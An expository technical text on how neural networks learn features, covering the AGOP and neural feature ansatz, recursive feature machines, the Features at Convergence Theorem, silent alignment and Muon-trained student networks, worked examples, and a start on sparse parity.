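Adding a third neuron with weights (1, 1) and a readout coefficient of zero doesn't change the function the network computes, so the AGOP stays the same. But WᵀW now has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), which is exactly four times the AGOP. Two networks can therefore compute the same function even though WᵀW is proportional to the AGOP in only one of them. If this proportionality is common in practice, the explanation must lie in how training sets the weights.

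### The neural feature ansatz

An ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer. The neural feature ansatz, which Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, is that after training

WᵀW ∝ (AGOP)^s

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Raising the AGOP to the power s keeps its eigenvectors (the perpendicular directions along which the matrix only stretches) and raises each eigenvalue (the amount of stretching) to that power. The 2022 version has s = 1, while the version that appeared in *Science* in 2024 has s = 1/2, according to Tansley and colleagues. For a deeper layer, W is that layer's weight matrix and the gradient is with respect to that layer's input.

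The original evidence came mostly from fully connected networks, including several trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The images were 96 × 96 pixels and in colour, so each matrix has 27,648 rows and columns. For the first layer, Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that the Pearson correlation between the entries of the two matrices was 0.993 for detecting a five o'clock shadow, 0.970 for a necktie, 0.998 for a smile and 0.991 for rosy cheeks. On 121 tabular classification tasks, the median correlation was above 0.85.

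The diagonal of WᵀW has one entry per pixel and colour, so it can be displayed as an image. In a network trained to detect glasses, this image showed the outline of glasses. A second network with a frozen first layer fitted the training data equally well but made more errors on test images.

The networks' first-layer weights started very close to zero, which makes a correlation of 0.99 much easier to reach. If the weights start at exactly zero, then after one gradient step every neuron's weights are a multiple of b, the label-weighted average of the inputs from the one-step analysis above. The output depends on x only through b·x, so its gradient is also always a multiple of b. Both matrices are therefore multiples of bbᵀ, and their correlation is exactly 1. Radhakrishnan and colleagues present this result as support for the ansatz, but it holds for any labels, including random ones that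 make b a meaningless direction.

The choice of score matters as well. Adding a constant to every entry of a matrix doesn't change its Pearson correlation with another matrix. In the two-neuron example, the correlation is 1 even though no power of the AGOP is proportional to the identity. Later papers often use cosine similarity, which treats each matrix as one long vector and gives 0.89 for the same pair. The choice probably matters less for matrices with hundreds of millions of entries.

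### Recursive feature machines

If networks learn features by amplifying the directions their output depends on, the same rule might work without a network. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this with kernel regression, whose fixed similarities normally rule out feature learning. Their algorithm, the recursive feature machine, measures the distance between inputs x and z using a matrix M:

distance² = (x − z)ᵀM(x − z)

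It starts with M equal to the identity, which gives ordinary distance, and then repeats two steps:

1. Fit a kernel regression in which similarity falls off with this distance.
2. Compute the AGOP of the fitted predictor and use it as the new M.

Many later versions use a power of the AGOP, commonly 1/2, in the second step, as *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) notes. If the first fit depends mainly on x₁, M might become a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.01. A difference of 1 in x₂ then counts as a distance of 0.1, so the next fit treats inputs that differ only in x₂ as nearly the same.

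This can work even when the first fit is poor. Suppose the target is h₁(u·x) + h₃(u·x), the sum of a linear and a cubic Hermite polynomial in one hidden direction u. A linear fit misses half the variance, but its gradient points along u at every input, so its AGOP is a multiple of uuᵀ and identifies the hidden direction exactly. The second fit then has effectively one input dimension. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves more generally that when a target depends on several directions, the AGOP of the first fit recovers them even if that fit's prediction error is still large.

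On 12 CelebA tasks, the leading eigenvector after one round of the algorithm had a correlation above 0.99 with that of a trained network's first layer. On the 121 tabular tasks, recursive feature machines averaged 85.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 83.8 per cent for the same kernel without feature learning and 79.4 per cent for neural networks. The gain over the plain kernel is modest, but it must come from the change in M, because nothing else differs. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) lists monitoring and steering AI models among the method's later applications. The method can also learn modular arithmetic, which a later section covers.

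These results show that the AGOP rule is sufficient to learn useful features. They don't show that gradient descent follows it.

### Why gradient descent produces the match

Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, started from the chain rule. Let k(x) be the gradient of the output with respect to the first layer's pre-activations, the values Wx before the activation function. Then ∇f(x) = Wᵀk(x), and averaging the outer products gives

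AGOP = WᵀKW

where K is the average of k(x)k(x)ᵀ. The neural feature matrix is the same expression with K removed. Some agreement is therefore built in, because the output cannot depend on a direction that W ignores.

Beaglehole and colleagues trained a network on the target x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₅ + x₅x₁, with further input coordinates that have no effect on the label. The cosine similarity between WᵀW and the AGOP reached 0.93. When they replaced K with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, the similarity fell to 0.53. This serves as a chance level, and the rest of the agreement came from the way K lined up with the weights.

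The form of the gradient explains this alignment. Each training example i changes W by an amount proportional to r_i k_i x_iᵀ, where k_i is k(x_i) and r_i is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. The changes to the weights are thus built from the same vectors k_i as K. Let X be the matrix with one example per row, R the diagonal matrix of the r_i, and C the table of dot products k_i·k_j. After one small step that changes the weights by ΔW,

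ΔWᵀΔW ∝ XᵀR C RX

ΔWᵀKΔW ∝ XᵀR C² RX

The two expressions differ only in the power of C. Squaring a matrix keeps its eigenvectors and exaggerates the differences between its eigenvalues, so the two results usually resemble each other. They are proportional if all the non-zero eigenvalues of C are equal. This happens in the limit for one class of very wide two-layer networks, with inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and a target that has a linear part. But Beaglehole and colleagues constructed datasets that disrupt the resemblance at the start of training.

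This argument concerns the change in the weights, but the ansatz concerns the weights themselves, which include their random starting values W₀. Including W₀ adds W₀ᵀW₀ and cross terms to the neural feature matrix, and adds similar terms to the AGOP. The centred correlation removes these terms by replacing W with W − W₀ in both matrices, leaving K unchanged. In networks including the image classifier VGG-11 and a small language model trained on Shakespeare, it was consistently higher than the ordinary correlation, particularly early in training and in deeper layers. When the starting weights were large, the ordinary correlation failed to develop because WᵀW still resembled the identity matrix.

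A high centred correlation is not evidence of much feature learning, because the argument above applies even to the first step, when the weights have hardly moved. A lazy network could therefore score close to 1. Beaglehole and colleagues also forced the first layer to change a lot by fixing the size of its updates. Both correlations then came close to 1 whatever the starting scale, and the features matched the target better.

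### How the power depends on depth

The best power s depends on the number of layers, at least in linear networks, where a full derivation is possible. A linear network has no activation functions, so it computes W_L…W₂W₁x, and its gradient is the same at every input. With two layers and several outputs,

AGOP = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁

If the layers are balanced, meaning that W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ, the AGOP becomes W₁ᵀW₁W₁ᵀW₁. This is the square of the neural feature matrix, so s = 1/2. Each extra balanced layer adds another factor of W₁ᵀW₁. Tansley and colleagues proved that for L layers the neural feature matrix is exactly the AGOP to the power 1/L.

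For example, suppose each of three layers stretches one direction by a factor of 2 and leaves another unchanged, so the whole network stretches the first direction by a factor of 8. The eigenvalues for the two directions are 64 and 1 in the AGOP, and 4 and 1 in W₁ᵀW₁. Taking the cube root of the AGOP's eigenvalues makes them match. Without the cube root, the directions would still match, but the AGOP would exaggerate the difference in their importance to the first layer.

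If the layers start out balanced, training in infinitely small steps keeps them balanced. If they start out unbalanced, weight decay (a penalty on large weights, described below) shrinks the difference between them exponentially. In one of Tansley and colleagues' experiments, with five linear layers and an unbalanced start, the cosine similarity between W₁ᵀW₁ and the fifth root of the AGOP rose from 0.915 before training to 1.000 after. The similarity was already high before training because a random first layer amplifies all directions to a roughly similar degree, and taking a small power of the AGOP, such as the fifth root, evens out its eigenvalues, which raises the similarity expected by chance.

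For non-linear networks there is no general formula for s, and the two-neuron network above shows that sometimes no power works. *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Nyström, 2026) uses a weaker condition, that the two matrices share their eigenvectors, with no rule linking the eigenvalues. The two-neuron network meets this condition. Nyström's analysis and experiments suggest that even this weaker alignment varies from layer to layer and is not a universal result of training.

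### The Features at Convergence Theorem

*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) replaced the educated guess with an equation that must hold when training has finished. The theorem (FACT) requires weight decay, which adds (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Training stops at a stationary point, where the total gradient is zero, so the gradient of this penalty exactly cancels the gradient of the loss on the data.

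Take any layer that multiplies its input h by W. Let g_i be the gradient of example i's loss with respect to the layer's output Wh_i. Setting the gradient with respect to W to zero gives

λW + (1/n)(g₁h₁ᵀ + … + g_n h_nᵀ) = 0

Now multiply on the left by Wᵀ. By the chain rule, Wᵀg_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input, written ∇ℓ_i. Rearranging gives

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) (∇ℓ₁h₁ᵀ + … + ∇ℓ_n h_nᵀ)

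The right-hand side, the FACT matrix, pairs the gradient of the loss with the input, whereas the AGOP pairs the gradient of the output with itself. The equation has no exponent to choose and no unknown constant of proportionality.

A one-weight network shows how the equation works. Let f(x) = wx, with a single example x = 1, y = 1, a loss of ½(w − 1)² and λ = 0.1. The total loss is lowest at w = 1/1.1 = 0.909, where w² = 0.826. The gradient of the loss with respect to x is (w − 1)w = −0.0826, and dividing it by −λ also gives 0.826. The equation is guaranteed only at a stationary point. At w = 0.5, which is not one, the formula gives 2.5 while w² is 0.25.

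Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained fully connected ReLU networks with five hidden layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The correlation between the FACT matrix and WᵀW stayed low for most of training, then rose sharply to nearly 1 as the networks converged. FACT's main limitation in practice is therefore that it cannot track features as they form. At the end of training, it generally matched the weights more closely than the AGOP did, on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

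A symmetrised version of FACT performed about as well as the AGOP when used as the update rule in a recursive feature machine, averaging 85.2 per cent accuracy over 120 tabular datasets, compared with 85.1 per cent for the AGOP. Boix-Adsera and colleagues offer a partial explanation for a common family of kernels. After FACT is multiplied by M, both matrices are sums of the same terms over pairs of training examples and differ only in how they weight each pair. Both weights grow as the two examples become more similar. In one experiment on modular arithmetic, the two sets of weights were nearly proportional.

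### A counterexample to the ansatz

Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed a task on which the AGOP and the weights come apart. The input has four coordinates and the target is

y = 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄

Nearly every input is the point (1, 1, 0, 0). With probability one in 100,000, the input is instead a random point whose coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2. The student has ten hidden units that square their inputs, so it can represent the target exactly.

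The AGOP is an average over inputs, so the common point dominates it. The target's gradient is (0.02x₂, 0.02x₁, x₄, x₃), which equals (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0) at the common point. This contributes 0.02² = 0.0004 to the diagonal entries for x₁ and x₂. The rare inputs have much larger gradients along x₃ and x₄, with an average square of 5/3, but after multiplying by their probability, they contribute 0.000017 to the entries for x₃ and x₄. If the student has learned the target, its AGOP gives x₁ and x₂ about 24 times as much importance as x₃ and x₄.

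The weights, by contrast, emphasise x₃ and x₄. Computing x₃x₄ takes larger weights than computing 0.02x₁x₂, however rarely x₃ and x₄ are non-zero. Weight decay favours small weights, and in a network that computes both terms exactly with the smallest possible penalty, the squared weights on x₃ and x₄ are about 14 times those on x₁ and x₂.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained the student for a million steps with λ = 0.00001. After training, the cosine similarity between WᵀW and the AGOP was below 0.068, while the similarity between WᵀW and FACT was 0.994. They also proved that for any fixed power, some version of this task makes the similarity with the AGOP as low as desired, so changing the power would not make the ansatz hold in general.

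The data were designed to produce this failure, so the result doesn't show how often the ansatz fails on ordinary data. Large mismatches also occur in less contrived settings. In some of the student networks in *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026), covered in the next section, the leading AGOP directions aligned closely with the teacher's (0.85 to 0.96), but only 29 to 50 per cent of the squared weight lay in the teacher's subspace. That is incompatible with s = 1, although the experiment did not test other powers.

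### Agreement does not show that the function is right

The ansatz and FACT both compare a network's weights with gradients of the same network. FACT involves the labels through the loss, but its derivation does not require them to be correct. The equation would hold exactly even for a network trained to a stationary point on randomly shuffled labels. Agreement between the weights and the AGOP likewise means only that the first layer amplifies what the output depends on, which may be the wrong thing.

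In one of several examples from Radhakrishnan and colleagues, a network learned to detect lipstick in CelebA photographs with 90.8 per cent test accuracy. The diagonals of WᵀW and the AGOP both highlighted the eyes. To check this, they replaced the lips in every test image with one person's lips, and accuracy fell by only 3.7 points. Doing the same with the eyes reduced it by 27.2 points, to not far above chance. The AGOP had correctly identified what the classifier was using, but its match with the weights did not show that this was the wrong part of the face.

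Ordinary test accuracy can also fail to reveal the problem. In another experiment, the training images of planes and trucks had a small star in one corner whose colour indicated the class. The network reached nearly 100 per cent training accuracy while its test accuracy was still about 80 per cent. With further training, WᵀW and the AGOP became concentrated on the star, and test accuracy rose to 99.4 per cent. The test images also contained the star, so this score is weak evidence of how well the network could tell planes from trucks without it.

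Checking whether a network has learned the right features requires information about the target. When the target is a known function, a natural reference is its expected gradient outer product (EGOP), which has the same form as the AGOP but uses the target's gradient and averages over the whole input distribution. For the five-variable target above, the EGOP is zero outside the rows and columns of the five relevant coordinates. Beaglehole and colleagues found that the trained network's AGOP and WᵀW both resembled the EGOP. This is evidence that the network learned the right features, whereas the similarity of 0.93 between WᵀW and the AGOP alone is not.

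Photographs come with labels but no formula for the target, so its gradients are unknown. Artificial images in which the relevant pixels are known are a partial substitute. In *AGOP as Explanation*, Katakam (2026) trained a small network on 8 × 8 images containing a four-pixel shape that determined the class. Katakam then scored the diagonal of the AGOP by its overlap with the true pixels, where 1 is a perfect match. In one task with the shapes in fixed positions, the overlap was 0.34, compared with 0.06 for a random map, and it kept improving after classification accuracy had levelled off. When the shape could appear anywhere, the overlap was only 0.08, even though the network could classify the images, because an average over the whole dataset cannot show a position that changes from image to image. The CelebA maps are probably easy to read because faces occupy roughly the same position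 in every photograph.

Even comparing a network's gradients with the target's true gradients does not show how accurate its predictions are. Tansley and colleagues point out that adding a large constant to a perfect predictor ruins its predictions but leaves its AGOP unchanged. A network can also predict well when its AGOP is very different from the target's. Suppose the target is x₂ + 0.1 cos(100x₁), with x₁ spread evenly between −π and π, and the network computes just x₂. Its error is never more than 0.1. But the cosine term changes quickly with x₁, so the target's average squared gradient is 50 along x₁ and 1 along x₂, while the network's is 0 and 1. The cosine similarity between the two AGOPs is 0.02.

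## Student networks that align with their teacher while the loss stays flat

During the single neuron's long search described above, the loss stays flat because the neuron has learned almost nothing about the hidden direction. The loss can also stay flat while a network learns the right directions quite accurately. The simplest case is a two-layer linear network that starts from very small weights.

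### Silent alignment

With one output, a two-layer linear network computes v·x, where v = a₁w₁ + … + a_m w_m. Suppose the target is u·x, with u of length 1, and the inputs are whitened, meaning that they vary equally in every direction. Training in infinitely small steps then changes the weights at the rates

da_j/dt = w_j·(u − v)

dw_j/dt = a_j(u − v)

While the weights are small, v is close to zero, so w_j moves only along u. Its component along u grows at rate a_j, and a_j grows at a rate equal to that component, so both grow roughly like e^t while the rest of w_j stays the same. The growing component soon dominates, and w_j points along u or −u. The loss has barely changed by then because v, a sum of products of two small numbers, is still close to zero.

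For example, a network might have 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, with each weight vector and the list of readout coefficients starting at length 0.0001. A typical neuron's overlap with u, ignoring sign, rises from 0.03 to 0.7 by t = 3.8. At that point v is only 0.001 per cent as long as u, far too short to affect the loss visibly. The output reaches half its final size at about t = 9.6. Starting from weights a hundred times smaller would delay this to t = 14.2, but the overlap would still reach 0.7 by t = 3.8.

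Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, named this effect silent alignment. They measured the cosine similarity between the NTK's table of similarities and a table built from the labels, in which two examples count as similar if they belong to the same class. In a two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones, this score levelled off at around t = 50, and the loss began to fall at around t = 300. In a larger image classifier trained on 100 whitened photographs, the score also levelled off before the loss began to fall.

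After the silent phase, the NTK changes mainly in overall size. Multiplying a kernel by a constant doesn't change the predictions of kernel regression, so the trained network should make nearly the same predictions as kernel regression with its final NTK. Atanasov and colleagues confirmed this on test images, and found that kernel regression with the initial NTK predicted the network's outputs poorly. A network trained in the rich regime can therefore end up equivalent to a kernel method whose kernel was learned from the data.

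The effect is weaker if the inputs are not whitened. The early weight updates then point along Σu instead of u, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. If two inputs have variances 1 and 0.25 and the true direction is (0.6, 0.8), the weights first align with (0.6, 0.2), whose overlap with the true direction is 0.82. They turn the rest of the way while the loss is falling. In networks with more than two layers, smaller starting weights delay the alignment and the drop in the loss by the same factor, so they don't make the two phases any more distinct.

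### Large singular values first

With several outputs, the target is a matrix. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) solves this case exactly for networks whose numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs are all large and in fixed proportion. For whitened inputs, the training data affect the network only through a matrix C, the average of yxᵀ over the training examples. C breaks down into separate links, each connecting one input direction to one output direction with a strength given by its singular value, c. The readout starts at zero and the hidden weights start at random, with squared lengths proportional to a small number ρ.

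While the weights are small, the part of the network's output that belongs to a link of strength c grows roughly like ρe^(2ct). A link of strength 1 therefore outgrows one of strength 0.5 by a factor of e^t, and the network's singular directions soon line up with those of C. The factor ρ is the same for every link and doesn't affect their relative sizes, so the time they take to line up depends on C but not on ρ.

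A link affects the loss noticeably only when ρe^(2ct) is close to 1, which happens at

t = log(1/ρ) / (2c)

Martin and colleagues describe this as a moving threshold. In the limit of small ρ, at time t = s log(1/ρ) the network has learned the singular values above 1/(2s) and none of the smaller ones. With ρ = 10⁻⁸, log(1/ρ) is about 18.4, and a target with three singular values would behave as follows.

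| Singular value | Approximate size in the network at t = 5 | Learned at about | Reducible loss left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | t = 9 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | t = 18 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 0.0000001 | t = 37 | 0% |

At t = 5, the network has already put the three links in the right order, with the first more than a hundred times the size of the second, but all three are too small to affect the loss. After that, the reducible loss is the sum of the squares of the singular values the network has not yet learned. In this limit, the directions are correct by then, so they add no error. A target with a few singular values gives a staircase-shaped loss curve, with a flat stretch before each drop. When C has very many singular values, the steps merge into a smooth curve.

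How fast the directions align depends on whether the network has enough hidden units. If there are more hidden units than non-zero singular values, the alignment error falls exponentially, at a rate set by the smallest of those values. If there are fewer, the network can keep only the largest ones, and it takes a long time to separate those just above the cut-off from those just below. The error then falls only in proportion to 1/t. Simulations with 500 inputs closely matched both predictions.

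This analysis does not cover generalisation. C comes from the training examples, so it contains sampling noise as well as the true relationship, and the network aligns with both. Martin and colleagues suggest that if the true relationship is stronger than the noise, the network should learn it first, and stopping training at the right time would leave most of the noise out. If noise produced the largest singular values, the network would learn the noise first under the same dynamics.

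Some evidence suggests a similar order in larger networks. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tracked the singular values and vectors of weight matrices during training and reports that the leading singular vectors stabilize earlier than the others. This doesn't show that they stabilize before the loss falls, or that they correspond to useful features.

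Some networks learn strong directions first without a silent phase. In the quadratic student networks that Ben Arous and colleagues studied, the time to learn a teacher direction is inversely proportional to its coefficient in the teacher, so the student again learns the strongest directions first. But each direction's share of the loss disappears as the student aligns with it. This is probably because the weight vectors start with a length of about 1, so by the time a direction dominates the weights, it is large enough to change the output.

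### Updates of fixed length

Small starting weights can hide alignment only near the beginning of training. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* describes a different cause, the optimiser, which is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. It can keep the loss flat for thousands of steps after the loss has fallen part of the way.

Ordinary gradient descent takes shorter steps as the gradient shrinks. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes steps whose length doesn't depend on the gradient's size. It keeps the singular directions of a layer's gradient matrix and sets every non-zero singular value to 1. If the gradient has full rank, the update has length η√M, where η is the learning rate and M is the smaller of the number of inputs and the number of hidden units. With 100 inputs, 50 hidden units and η = 1.5, every step has length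 10.6, whether the loss is large or nearly zero.

A linear regression with two weights shows how steps of fixed length can keep the loss nearly flat while the weights align with the correct direction. Suppose the correct weights are (0, 1), the loss is w₁² + 0.001(w₂ − 1)², and every update has length 0.3 and points against the gradient. If training starts at (0.15, 0), the gradient is almost entirely along w₁, so w₁ alternates between 0.15 and −0.15, which keeps the loss at about 0.15², or 0.0225. The error in w₂ shrinks by 0.2 per cent per step. After 500 steps, the weights are (0.15, 0.63), and their overlap with the correct direction has risen from 0 to 0.97, while the loss has fallen by less than 4 per cent.

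With a suitable learning rate, gradient descent would bring the loss in this example down to zero, so the floor comes from the optimiser and not the task. Kumar proved versions of this result for linear regression with any number of weights, provided training has already come close to a regular alternation. The height of the floor is proportional to η². Errors last longest in directions where the inputs vary little, and these errors also affect the loss least.

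### ReLU students trained with Muon

Linear regression has only one layer, so Kumar also tested networks with a hidden layer. The students had 100 inputs, 30 to 80 ReLU units and a frozen readout that weighted every unit equally. The teachers had 4 to 20 perpendicular directions and used either ReLU or one of its smooth relatives, GELU and SiLU. Each of the 33 configurations combined a teacher, a student width and a learning rate close to the limit of stability. Kumar trained five students per configuration for 8,000 steps, using all 15,000 examples at every step.

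After a short initial phase, the loss alternated between a high and a low value at successive steps, so the average over each pair of steps is more useful. In the clearest cases, this average stayed level or rose while the student kept aligning with the teacher. In one run with a SiLU teacher of 20 directions, the loss rose from 1.92 to 2.06 over the second half of training, while the smallest squared cosine between the student's subspace (the span of its leading AGOP eigenvectors) and the teacher's increased by 0.43.

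The smallest squared cosine was still rising during the second half of training in 29 of the 33 configurations. In three of the other four, it had already reached about 0.99. In the last, which had a ReLU teacher with four directions and the largest learning rate, it fell slightly and ended at 0.67.

Alignment failed in all three configurations that used ReLU teachers with 16 or more directions. The smallest squared cosine rose a little in the second half but finished between 0.07 and 0.10, so each student missed at least one direction almost completely. The average squared cosine was much higher, at least 0.72 in a related set of runs that included one of these three configurations. For students of GELU and SiLU teachers with 16 or 20 directions, the smallest squared cosine finished between 0.42 and 0.85.

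These results show that alignment can improve for thousands of steps without the loss falling, but not how common this is. Kumar chose the examples for closest study from an initial search, using a score that was higher when the loss stayed flat and alignment rose. Repeating the chosen examples with about 50 random seeds makes flukes unlikely, but the selection still favours settings where the effect is strong.

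### The mean-field theorem

Kumar also proved that a network can recover the teacher's subspace exactly before its loss falls. The theorem applies to the mean-field limit, in which the student has infinitely many hidden units and trains on the whole input distribution instead of a finite sample. The teacher has r ≥ 2 ReLU units with perpendicular directions, and the input dimension must be at least 64r and at least r + 400. The student's readout is frozen at a very small positive value, and its constant term is refitted at every step.

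The result requires a large κ, the ratio of the starting weights' size to the size of an update. At the start, the output is equally sensitive to every input direction. After at most about κ/10 steps, the leading r eigenvectors of the AGOP span exactly the teacher's subspace, while the loss is still within 1 per cent of its starting value. Later the loss falls by at least 3 per cent of the target's variance. Halving the readout roughly doubles the time before that drop.

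The delay comes from the small readout, which makes the student's output negligible at first, so the loss stays close to the variance of the target. The small readout also makes the gradient small, but Muon's updates don't depend on the gradient's size, so the hidden weights move as fast as they would with a larger readout. This is closer to silent alignment than to the two-weight example, because the flat stretch comes at the start of training. The theorem proves that alignment can come first in a non-linear network, but it doesn't cover a loss that alternates between two values, so it doesn't explain the plateaus in the 33 configurations.

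Exact recovery of the subspace is also a limited result, because the theorem guarantees only that the output is more sensitive to the teacher's directions than to the others. The difference may be small. Suppose the teacher uses 2 of 402 input directions, and the AGOP's eigenvalues are 10 per cent larger for those 2 than for the rest. The two leading eigenvectors would span the teacher's subspace exactly, but about 99.5 per cent of the output's total squared sensitivity would still lie in irrelevant directions.

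### Direction and weight mass

It therefore helps to measure how much of a network lies in the teacher's subspace, as well as whether its leading directions match. AGOP mass is the share of the output's total squared sensitivity that lies in the subspace, and weight mass is the same share for the first layer's total squared weights. The chance level for both is the number of teacher directions divided by the number of inputs. Kumar measured both in four ReLU students after long training runs.

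| Teacher directions, out of 100 inputs | Chance level | AGOP mass | Weight mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6% | 90% | 35% |
| 8 | 8% | 85% | 29% |
| 10 | 10% | 83% | 29% |
| 12 | 12% | 84% | 50% |

The weight mass in the teacher's subspace is three to six times the chance level, so the weights concentrated there, though far less than the output's sensitivity did.

The two shares can differ this much because the irrelevant parts of different neurons' weights partly cancel. Suppose the teacher has one direction, and each of 50 neurons has a component of 1 along it and a random component of length 1.5 at right angles to it. The weight mass is 1/(1 + 1.5²), or 31 per cent. On a typical input about 25 neurons are active, and the output's gradient is proportional to the sum of their weight vectors. The components along the teacher's direction add up to 25, while the random ones add up to a vector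 of length about 8. Squaring these lengths gives a sensitivity share of about 90 per cent along the teacher's direction.

Muon's updates probably help keep the weights spread out. Each full-rank update has equal size in all M singular directions, so if the gradient cleanly separates the r teacher directions from the rest, only about r/M of the update's squared length can go to them. For a teacher with 8 directions and a student with 50 hidden units, that is 16 per cent, and the measured share at the end of training was 15.7 per cent. The other 84 per cent moves the weights in irrelevant directions. Kumar notes that this split is consistent with the low weight mass but doesn't by itself explain the measured values.

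### Refitting the readout

The frozen readout could explain why the students' loss was still high even though they had found most of the right directions. Refitting the readout seems a natural way to test this. Kumar removed every component of the hidden weights outside the student's own leading AGOP directions, then fitted a new readout to the training data. This procedure uses no information about the teacher's directions. In the six ReLU configurations with the clearest plateaus, the actual training loss was 5 to 11 times the refitted loss.

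The gap shows that the learned directions could support much better predictions than the student was making. It doesn't show that the readout caused the poor predictions, because the procedure changes the features as well as the readout. It removes components from the hidden weights, which in networks like those in the table could discard more than half of the squared weight. That weight adds noise to every hidden unit, so removing it might lower the loss a great deal even with the original readout. Kumar did not measure the loss after removing the components but keeping the original readout, which would be needed to separate the two effects.

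Refitting only the readout gives a more modest result. Kumar trained deeper ReLU students, with 6 to 16 hidden layers and residual connections (each layer adds its output to its input), using large steps for the first layer and very small steps for the rest. Over an 800-step window, the smallest squared cosine typically rose by 0.38 to 0.52, while the average loss changed by less than 3 per cent. A new readout fitted to the last hidden layer and tested on new inputs improved by only 5 to 7 per cent over the same window. In these networks, a large gain in alignment made the final features only slightly more useful for predictions on new data.

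### Freezing the later layers

The small steps in the later layers were essential. In students with eight hidden layers, Kumar switched training of the later layers on or off at step 500, while the first layer trained throughout. The loss figures below cover steps 700 to 1,500.

| Later layers before step 500 | Later layers after step 500 | Change in average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Training | −9.7% |
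| Training | Frozen | −3.0% |
| Frozen | Training | −10.8% |

Alignment kept improving in all three cases. The switch therefore controlled whether better features lowered the loss, but didn't stop the first layer from learning them. This is stronger evidence than the refit, because only the later layers' ability to adapt changed at step 500.

The position of the trained layer also mattered. The average loss fell by 21 per cent when the only later layer trained was the one directly after the first, but the loss stayed within 5 per cent of its starting value in 45 of 48 runs when it was the one next to the readout. A layer next to the changing features can apparently use them, whereas the layer next to the readout receives them only after several frozen layers have transformed them.

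### Momentum, approximation and other networks

All of these experiments used an exact form of Muon that practitioners don't normally run. Standard Muon replaces the exact calculation with a few rounds of Newton–Schulz iteration, an approximation that takes less compute, and applies it to momentum, a running average of past gradients. Kumar tested both changes in the eight-layer students with their later layers frozen.

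With exact updates, 23 of 24 runs combined a flat loss with improving alignment. A more accurate version of Muon's approximation gave the same count, but the usual version gave none. Nesterov momentum, a common variant, sped up alignment so much that the smallest squared cosine was at least 0.95 by the start of the measurement window, leaving little to learn during a plateau. With ordinary momentum at a typical setting, the student never learned the weakest teacher direction. With Muon's usual approximation and Nesterov momentum, the combination used in practice, the smallest squared cosine drifted down from 0.37 to 0.30.

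The plateau caused by a small readout is more robust than the other kind. In students with one hidden layer, it persisted under both the usual approximation and momentum when training used the whole input distribution, but training on small random batches with momentum shortened it. Its greater robustness makes sense because a small readout keeps the loss flat however the hidden weights move, while the other kind of plateau depends on a precise back-and-forth between two values.

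Results varied in other networks. When the width of the eight-layer student was doubled from 32 to 64 units, it still aligned well, but the loss fell by 10 per cent. At a width of 128, the student never learned the weakest direction, although Kumar didn't retune the learning rate for that width. Networks without residual connections did not reliably reach the plateau at any learning rate tested. In a small transformer with a known four-dimensional target, the average squared cosine rose by only 0.009 while the loss was flat. Small image classifiers also sometimes reached a flat, alternating loss, but their alignment with a reference subspace did not improve during it.

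## Sparse parity: progress that the error does not show

In the sparse parity task, the input is a list of n values, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is the product of k of them. The experimenter picks those k coordinates at random, and the network has to find them. Finding only some of them does not lower the loss, whereas a student that finds one of several teacher directions can usually lower its loss a little.

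With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets. Suppose the right one is {4, 17, 30}, so the label is x₄x₁₇x₃₀, and a network has already found coordinates 4 and 17. Whatever values those two take, x₃₀ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and so is the label. Any prediction based only on x₄ and x₁₇ is therefore right half the time, no more often than one based on none of the correct coordinates. The same is true of any group of coordinates that lacks one of the three, even a group of 49.

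The data contain enough information to identify the correct set, but finding it is computationally difficult. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, so after 30 examples the chance that any wrong set still fits them all is about 1 in 55,000. Transforming the label, which helped with z³ − 3z above, does not help here because the label takes only two values. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), researchers conjecture that ordinary fully connected networks need at least about n^(k−1) gradient steps on fresh examples, and they have proved this under extra assumptions. For n = 50 and k = 3, that is 2,500 steps, ignoring constants.

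### The plateau and the random-search explanation

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of networks on this task, including two-layer networks with ReLU and polynomial activations, single neurons with oscillating activations, products of linear functions, and transformers. With n = 50 and k = 3, the error typically stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then dropped abruptly. The number of steps before the drop grew roughly as a power of n, and the power was larger for larger k.

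The plateau was absent in very wide two-layer networks with polynomial activations. This makes sense because expanding (w·x)^k produces every product of k different coordinates, including the correct one. With enough such neurons, the readout can start fitting the label before the hidden weights have changed much.

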